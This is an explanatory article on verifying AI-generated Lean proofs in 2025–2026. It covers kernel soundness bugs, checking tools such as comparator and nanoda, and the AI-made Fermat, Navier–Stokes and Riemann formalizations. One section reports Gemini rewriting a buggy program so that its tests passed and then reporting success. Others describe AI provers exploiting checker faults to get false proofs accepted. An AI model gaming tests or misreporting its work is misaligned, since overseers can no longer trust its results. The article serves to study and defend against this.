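Experts can also write the statement themselves, preferably before anyone has a proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that for Erdős Problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle formalize the proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". The whole task took two to three hours. *Formal Conjectures* provides many such statements in advance. In 2026 people used them to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomials, and OpenAI adapted one for its Navier–Stokes proof. A statement others wrote earlier can still be wrong, but whoever supplies the proof had no chance to adjust it.

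None of these tests provides a certificate that a formal statement is faithful. A checker can only compare statements written in its own formal language, and what Erdős or a contest organizer had in mind is not written in that language. Someone could formalize it, but this second statement might also be unfaithful. Formalizing a problem can even show that the original wording was ambiguous. Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 failed because its wording left out necessary conditions, and the website now has a more precise version.

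### The "slopless" debate

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that formal proofs can contain "slop", a common word for careless AI output. In one example, its two writers, who had years of experience with formal methods, asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program first, ran the tests on its own version and reported that they passed. A model that translates a program or a theorem into Lean can make the same kind of substitution.

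The post also warns that a proof may rest on assumptions unsuitable for its purpose. Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which lets one prove that something exists without giving a way to find it. Most mathematicians accept such proofs, but they don't help someone who needs an algorithm. In the proof assistant ACL2, users can mark code as trusted, and the post uses this to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. A careful colleague would notice the mark, but the post's writers think one should plan for AI systems that look for any way to earn their reward.

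*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) claims that because Lean's kernel verifies all of AlphaProof's outputs, they are as reliable as the axioms of mathematics, "completely eliminating" hallucinations. This is reasonable for the steps of a proof, if the kernel is sound. But the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem, and people had to supply the statements for the Olympiad problems.

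*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues more modestly that the verifier should check the answer while a person checks the question. This saves a lot of work when the question is short and the proof is long, but less when the statement depends on many new definitions. Formal proofs also make some bad claims easier to dismiss. One participant in the discussion of the alleged Collatz proof remembered having to read obscure documents to find out why they were nonsense, whereas now one can often just point out that the code doesn't compile.

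The post's writers don't want to give up formal proof either. They work on software that AI systems write and prove correct, and think the most promising way forward is better ways to work out and test specifications, along with more secure proof checkers. A commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than fundamental difficulty, and that Lean is already much closer to secure than other things one could train AI systems against.

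The same commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are random rather than manipulated. This prevents a model from choosing a convenient statement. It protects less against a system that searches for any proof or disproof, which can exploit an honest mistake like the forgotten zero as easily as a deliberate one.

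## Checking proofs from untrusted authors, and errors found in the checkers, 2025–2026

A Lean file is a program as well as a proof. Its tactics can run any code on the computer that builds the file, and other code in it can change how Lean reads or displays a statement. This rarely matters to people checking their own work, but anyone checking a file from a stranger, or from an AI model rewarded for every accepted proof, has to guard against misuse of these features as well as mistakes.

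The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. Honest authors want a valid proof, although they and their tactics may make errors. A malicious file is designed to mislead the user or exploit a fault in the system. The guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because a program that tries many files and keeps whatever passes can produce the same file as someone deliberately forging a proof.

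### Five levels of checking

The guide describes four levels of checking, and Lean's developers have since recommended adding a second kernel:

| Check | Threats it removes | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Build the file and look for errors | Unfinished proofs of the theorem itself, bugs in tactics | Gaps in the lemmas it relies on |
| List the axioms | Placeholders and extra axioms anywhere in the proof | Code that registers a theorem without asking the kernel |
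| Replay the compiled proofs with lean4checker | Theorems registered in this way, bugs in how Lean passes proofs to the kernel | Corrupted compiled files, a changed statement |
| Run comparator | Corrupted files, a changed statement, harmful code in the build | Faults in the kernel, in comparator or its sandbox, and in the trusted statement |
| Run a second kernel as well | Faults that only one kernel has | Faults that both have, or that one proof can combine |

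Two blue ticks next to a theorem in the editor show that it has passed the first check. The ticks appear even if the theorem depends on a lemma containing `sorry`, which Lean users can write in place of an unfinished proof. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom, so the second check reveals it. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms. One makes propositions equal if they imply each other, another is the axiom of choice, and the third lets users treat equivalent objects as equal.

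The list of axioms comes from the same running copy of Lean that executed the author's code, and that code may have tampered with Lean's records. lean4checker therefore starts afresh from the compiled files and rechecks every stored proof with the kernel. It assumes that these files have the right internal structure, but a determined author can create files that don't.

### Comparator

Comparator, the strictest of the official tools, works in this order:

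1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a "challenge" file that the proof's author cannot change.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and blocks the network.
3. It exports the finished proof as text.
4. Outside the sandbox, it reads the text, replays the proof in the kernel, and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.

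A January 2026 discussion shows why comparator needs the text export in step 3. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) used low-level code to put an invalid number into a compiled file. The kernel accepted two contradictory comparisons between this number and an ordinary one, which gave him a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's only listed axiom was a standard one. Lean4checker and SafeVerify, an independent tool that compares submissions with a trusted statement, accepted the file because they load compiled files straight into memory. Comparator rejected it because exporting the invalid number as text turned it into an ordinary number, for which the proof no longer worked.

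Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in Hanson's thread that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts for speed. The kernel is meant to receive objects built by Lean's own functions and does not inspect every piece of memory it reads. Böving doubted that anyone could remove this weakness from the kernel itself and suspected that Rocq's kernel has a similar one. SafeVerify's developer blocked the example about five and a half hours after Hanson posted it.

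Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone except AI companies should care about such tricks. He worried more that reading a proof properly means running its code in an editor, where it could take over the reader's computer. Böving replied that comparator is meant for automated competitions and for people who need to settle publicly whether a claimed proof is real. Its sandbox reduces the danger to the computer, but a mathematician who opens the file in an ordinary editor doesn't have this protection.

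### Trusting the compiler

Some proofs need the result of a long calculation. The kernel can do the calculation by its own rules, as Coq's kernel did for the four colour theorem, but this may be slow. Lean's tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the compiler and hand-written replacements for some of Lean's functions. These replacements are faster than the original definitions but come with no proof that the two agree.

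In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a disagreement of this kind. As Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains, its researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of reviewing code. It concerned a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a program asks for one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gives the empty text. The compiled version returned the whole original text instead. A proof could therefore establish two facts about the same piece of text:

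- By the definition, it is empty.
- By `native_decide`, it is "a truly marvelous proof".

Together these make an empty text equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The researchers used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blue ticks appeared. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part, a memory error, about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days.

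Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. It had accepted a proof from the axioms it was given, and one of them was false. A reader who listed the axioms would have seen a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name. Up to Lean 4.28, every proof that used `native_decide` relied on the same few axioms, while later versions create separate ones for each theorem, according to Axiom Math's *verify proof*. To allow `native_decide`, a checking service may therefore accept any axiom whose name fits a pattern. Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code, because an author can give a false axiom a matching name.

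Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check proofs that use `native_decide`, because they don't have access to the compiler. Anyone who wants the assurance these tools provide has to avoid `native_decide`, which also rules out some useful tactics, such as `bv_decide`. This tactic sends questions about fixed-size numbers to a SAT solver, then checks the solver's log with a compiled checker that has been proved correct. The Lean Language Reference describes such limited uses as generally trustworthy, because the code involved is fixed and people have examined it.

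### A second kernel

Kernels written by other people can also check the same proof from the exported text. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. Carneiro (2023) announced it in *Lean4Lean* as a direct port of the official kernel's C++ code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

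Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by speed. On November 28, 2026, it listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, and used 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Fifteen checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all the invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but does not make it unsound.

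A second check need not take long. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and nanoda took 16 minutes. The fastest entry took about one minute.

A perfect score in the Arena means only that a checker has none of the faults that people have already written tests for. The 36 entries are also not all independent. Some are the same program compiled in two ways, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an entry that began as a copy of nanoda.

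Independence makes a large difference to the value of a second kernel. For a given faulty proof,

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

Suppose each kernel accepts one in 1,000 proofs that contain a random mistake. This rate is invented, and the real rates are probably far lower. If the kernels' errors are independent, both accept about one in a million of these faulty proofs. If the second kernel copied the relevant code from the first, it accepts every faulty proof that the first accepts, so the risk stays at one in 1,000.

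The one-in-a-million figure is also per attempt. If a program generates a million faulty proofs with independent random mistakes, there is about a 63 percent chance that both kernels accept at least one. AI provers make attempts on this scale, although most bad attempts fail for simple reasons that any kernel detects.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted it. A year earlier, readers had dismissed an alleged proof of the conjecture because it didn't compile.

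Kiran Gopinathan found the reason on July 28 by reducing the file to a short proof of False. In Lean, False is a proposition that should have no proof, and anyone who has a proof of it can prove every other statement. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later described the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The official kernel's fault concerned data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree in which each branching point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one with an auxiliary type. Some types take a phantom parameter, which none of their contents mention. The translation dropped this parameter along with the expression the author had supplied for it, so the kernel never checked that expression. An expression that broke the typing rules could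 therefore go undetected and lead to a proof of False.

Writing such a definition in the normal way would have produced an error, because another part of Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. Exploiting the fault required the file to contain a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the hidden expression, but it had an unrelated fault. A projection is an expression that picks one field out of a record, and it includes the name of the type that record should have. The older nanoda did not check that name. The official kernel skipped the hidden expression in Kumar's file and the older nanoda wrongly accepted it, so the file passed both.

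A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda and it had been fixed, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. According to the extracts that skybrian quotes, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such faults.

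De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and a new version came out the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the fault could be exploited even through comparator. It advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well, and promises more testing and more independent checkers. Two weeks later, version 4.33.0 also made the official kernel compare the names in projections, a check that nanoda had been missing.

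Both kernels accepted Kumar's file every time, so multiplying their error rates does not limit the risk from a file like it. An author who wants both kernels to accept a false proof has to find a fault in the first, find a fault in the second, and exploit both in one proof. If the author had an even chance of succeeding at each task, the risk would be one in eight, 125,000 times the figure for random mistakes. The author can also download both kernels and privately test files until one works, and the recipient sees only that one. A second kernel still makes the author's work harder, because the author may fail to find the second fault or to combine it with the first, but random error rates can't be used to calculate how much harder.

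### More faults by September

The Collatz case was one of several that summer. Three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers repaired another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting this fault required the author's code to run in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected.

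The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the false disproof. Only two of those five bugs could make comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran only the official kernel. Most of the other changes added checks as a precaution.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repairs, which came out on August 21:

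| Fault | What went wrong | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers about equality | The kernel's answer about two expressions could depend on which others it had compared before | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Test for propositions | When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting it | Nanoda accepted the false proof, while lean4lean probably does not have the fault |
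| Reference counter | A counter of how often an object is in use could overflow, so that Lean released memory it still needed | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The first fault arose even though all the stored answers were correct. The kernel's equality test is cautious and sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but return "no" when comparing a and c directly. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after the first two comparisons it would return "yes" for the third. With a carefully built data type, an author could use this change to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that contradicted its own type.

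The second fault let an author extract data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that a suitable number exists might use 2 and another might use 3, so if anyone could recover the number from the proof, 2 would equal 3. The kernel has a rule against extracting data this way, but it applied the rule only to things it recognized as propositions.

Nanoda had the same fault, although Bailey had written it separately. Yang and colleagues never found such a shared fault in their random tests of compilers, but a deliberate search covers unusual cases that random tests rarely reach, and two careful programmers may overlook the same case. An author could have used a single idea to exploit this fault and get an invalid proof accepted by both kernels.

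The third fault, like the overflow found through lean-zip, was in Lean's runtime, and exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean4lean uses the same runtime, so adding it as a second kernel would not have removed the runtime from the trusted base. The August release also needed a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results. Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those earlier versions.

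The developers also added defences against faults they had not yet found. The kernel now checks the recursion rules it generates, and it does not calculate with numbers larger than 128 megabytes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (September 14, 2026) notes that Selsam's three faults all required deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who receive proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who check only their own. The later Arena results support this for Mathlib, which the repaired kernel and nanoda both accept.

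### Comparing soundness records

In March 2026, before any of these reports, Stérin had run an experiment to look for proofs of False in several kernels. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that experts had given more precise hints for the Rocq search, which may explain some of the difference. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a kernel is sound. Between July 22 and September 14, Lean's release notes listed eight soundness faults in the official kernel and the code around it.

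The number of known faults in a system depends on how many people look for them, how good their tools are and whether the developers publish what they find. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who were proving that a checker for Coq was correct, wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. A system with fewer reports may be more reliable, or it may have attracted less attention. Lean received a lot of attention in 2026 because AI companies were using it to train models and to announce results.

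In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Isabelle co-creator Lawrence Paulson responds to the false disproof by recalling that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He adds that a "monstrous" new one could turn up tomorrow.

### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura and Paulson draw different lessons from the Collatz case. De Moura argues in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed faults in two programs, and one of those faults had already been fixed. Users therefore need a second kernel and current versions of both. He also points out that Lean's logic was sound and only its implementation was wrong, which is the kind of error a separate implementation can catch.

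Paulson asks why the kernel had to handle such complicated definitions. Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner's LCF design, and their kernels have no rules for nested data types. A separate program constructs each new type from a few basic rules, and the kernel checks every step. If that program failed to examine a parameter, the construction would fail or prove something weaker, just as a faulty tactic does. Lean and Rocq build the rules for data types and recursion into the kernel, so a mistake there can make a false statement provable.

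To follow that design, Lean's users would have to give up the speed of a kernel that runs functions directly and wait for someone to redesign a system that a large library depends on. Adding nanoda to a check takes much less work.

The faults of 2026 give each proposal some support. A kernel like HOL Light's could not have had the fault in nested types, and it has no rule for extracting data from proofs. But fewer rules would not have prevented the counter overflow or the errors in GMP, which lie in software beneath the kernel. A separate kernel in Rust, such as nanoda, is safe from the overflow, but nanoda still accepted the false proof that relied on the test for propositions. The proposals can be combined, because a smaller kernel is easier to write a second time.

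## Two machine-written proofs published in September 2026

In August 2026, while Lean's developers were repairing these faults, a team of AI agents wrote the largest Lean proof up to that time. It has 13 million lines, about a thousand times as many as van Benthem Jutting's translation of Landau's book, and the agents finished it in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in September. It proves Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer exposed a serious gap in an earlier version and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

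In the same month OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question it addressed was still open, and Lean had accepted the proof before any outside expert had read it. By contrast, experts had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for thirty years before Lean checked it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The numbers in a counterexample would define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then leads to a simpler modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so there is no counterexample. Most of the research behind these steps had never been formalized. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize it since 2024. The plan for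 its current phase, funded until 2029, is to assume some results known by the late 1980s, but Claude's version assumes none of them.

Dozens of agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his colleagues at Columbia University. Each "card" holds one theorem statement. An agent proving one card can use the statements of other cards, even if nobody has proved them yet. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

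Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. These reviews saved effort, but the final theorem doesn't depend on them.

On the evening of August 17, Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved. But it had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements that proof relied on. Two statements whose proofs relied on each other could both have passed, which is the circular reasoning that PalRUP's numbering rule prevents in SAT logs. When a colleague asked whether the theorem was now formalized, one agent drafted a reply saying it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

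The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. This build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Anthropic then ran comparator, which confirmed the statement and replayed the whole proof in Lean's kernel. It also ran a second kernel, nanoda, with small changes for speed, and nanoda accepted every step. Both kernels had known faults that summer, but the files are public, so anyone can repeat the check with repaired versions.

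### What still had to be read

A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read the 13 million lines, because the kernels have checked them. The statement does need a reader. Written out in full, Mathlib's version is

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The three `≠ 0` conditions are necessary because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement contains no subtraction or division, and it uses only definitions that much of Mathlib depends on. Comparator had compared the agents' theorem with a reference file that imports only Mathlib. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the agents' theorem.

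The proof uses many new definitions, for objects such as modular curves, and some of them may be wrong. If so, some lemmas are not about what their names suggest. The final theorem would still be correct, since it follows from those lemmas by valid steps and doesn't mention the objects. The Kakeya theorem is different because `IsKakeya` appears in its statement, so an error in that definition would change what was proved.

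Anyone who wants to reuse a lemma has to read its definitions, because the agents proved the theorems of Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. According to the project's documentation, none of these results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

Checking the proof with a complete build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores and needs 512 gigabytes of memory, so most people will rely on a report that it succeeded. Anthropic ran comparator and nanoda itself. It also sent the proof to Buzzard, who said that it "proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Anthropic does not say how he checked this.

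Buzzard thinks the same methods could formalize much of modern mathematics, find errors in published proofs and reduce referees' work. They would also make it cheaper to check proofs written by language models, which people now check slowly and at great expense. He considers such formalizations "robust enough to be built upon".

Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published with the proof, is less favourable on this point and says that the proof would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and the published version has no comments. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant changing 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files. Buzzard's project is slower because people review every change and write general theorems that others can use.

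The documentation also states that the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". This matters little to readers who want to know why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because they can read Wiles's paper or one of several expositions of it. It would matter more for a new theorem, which has no such literature.

### A smooth force that breaks a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations say how a fluid's velocity u changes over time. The main one is

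∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up friction inside the fluid, differences in the pressure p, and an outside force f, such as stirring. The number ν is the fluid's viscosity. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. The official description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements and accepts a proof of any one:

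| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Smooth flows stay smooth for ever |
| B | Repeating | None | Smooth flows stay smooth for ever |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. Statements A and B could still be true, since they concern fluids with no external force acting on them.

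OpenAI began the work on September 1, using a new internal model, and gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. About 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found a proof on September 5, 88 hours after the start. An existing model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

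The allowance for an outside force gives the prover a useful freedom. One can choose almost any velocity and pressure, put them into the equation, and calculate the force that makes it hold:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

The hard part is choosing a velocity that becomes infinite while this force stays smooth. OpenAI's proof uses a shrinking vortex that stretches and spins ever faster. Several terms in the formula grow without limit, but they cancel to leave a smooth sum. The proof also has to rule out a second solution that starts from the same state, is subject to the same force and never breaks down.

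### Who has checked the Navier–Stokes result

The formal statement is harder to read than Fermat's Last Theorem because it depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and solutions. If a version of statement C did not require a smooth force, it would be trivial to prove. A smooth velocity and pressure always give a smooth force in the formula above, so a force with a sudden jump could have no smooth solution. The kernel would accept this proof even though it would be irrelevant to the prize problem.

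Someone therefore has to read the version OpenAI adapted from *Formal Conjectures*. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who has criticized the formalization, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Quanta Magazine reported in September that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Few had read the 166-page paper. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he doubted anybody had fully checked it, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The European Mathematical Society said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved" (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026).

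The Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require that a solution be in print for two years and win general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing BBC News, reported that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released that proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day two outside organizations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified that its statement and proof were correct.

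### The Lean proof and the written proof

On October 6 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in its paper. They first show how this can happen with a school exercise. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The exercise is to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1; the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but the original argument is still wrong.

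Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper solves the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions and N measures the rate of change along a fixed direction. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5.

One can see where the extra derivative comes from by splitting F into waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers, and |k| is its size. If F has s bounded derivatives, the wave's height is at most a constant times 1/|k|^s. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and undoing N multiplies it by up to another |k|. The result is

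|k|^(m + 1 − s).

In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent is below −2, so both s = m + 4 (exponent −3) and s = m + 5 (exponent −4) work. The paper's bound is therefore correct if its estimate for undoing N is correct. But the Lean theorem assumes more about F and does not prove the paper's version.

The second example comes from the part that rules out another solution. The paper supposes that there are two, with difference w, and shows that w must be zero. One step limits the effect of pressure inside a ball of radius R. Apart from constants, both versions of this limit contain the same second term, but their first terms differ:

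| Version | First term |
|---|---|
| Paper | (B + 1)√B / R |
| Lean | (√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) |

B measures the size of w inside the ball, and A measures how quickly w varies there. The Lean proof splits the expression differently and uses other inequalities, which is why A appears in its bound. The paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Their objection concerns the written argument, although they do not claim that the paper contains an error. A model that keeps revising its Lean code until the checker accepts it may repair a faulty step or replace a sound one, and the checker's acceptance does not show which happened. The theorem holds either way, provided that the formal statement is right, but the paper's own argument is then uncertified and needs referees like any other. Hales's original text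 was in a similar position after Flyspeck, because the formal proof followed a reorganized argument.

OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times. This would explain the differences, but the Lean check would then cover only one proof. The code's description calls it a formalization of the "results" in the paper. That is enough for the main theorem, but a reader who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can't cite the Lean code for the lemma as the paper states it.

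Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, the number doesn't exist, and a faithful translator should stop. Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation would still compile. For general equations, no program can decide whether such a number exists, even if it could call another program that solved the halting problem.

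This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text. It has much less bearing on a single paper, where a reader can compare one lemma at a time. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described the discrepancy in each in about three minutes. Confirming that it was right took careful work by hand, and they expect there are more discrepancies.

### Truth without understanding

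Mathematicians want the written argument to be right because they hope to learn from it. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration that 25 Fields Medal winners initiated in September 2026. It describes solving problems as a tool for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight" and warns that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage mathematics.

The Riemann proof shows that mathematicians can be confident a proof is correct before they fully understand it. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, though he noted that nobody yet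 fully understood it. He was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In October OpenAI also said that a model had solved the first part of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on November 10 they said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The physicists published the Lean code, but the written proof was still secret.

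Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand, but may be the only way to keep up with the amount of mathematics AI systems produce. Buzzard made a related criticism at a Royal Society meeting in October, saying the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

People may still extract an explanation later. The Lean files contain every step, and readers who already know a theorem is true can look for the proof's main ideas without worrying that the effort will be wasted. Nobody knows how long this will take for a proof of many millions of lines.

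### Who deserves the credit

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released AI-assisted results on the Euler equations with an outside force. Their work built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means. OpenAI's solution of the full Navier–Stokes problem did follow a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using.

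OpenAI acknowledges that it started the project after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with the two mathematicians. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, and it recognizes their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI first said that anonymized data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

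The Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because a kernel accepts a copied proof as readily as an original one. Settling it would require records of who saw what and when, and most of those records belong to OpenAI. Under the Clay Institute's rules, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the institute may mention prior work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award.

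### Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

On October 6, the day that Bastounis and colleagues' paper appeared, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

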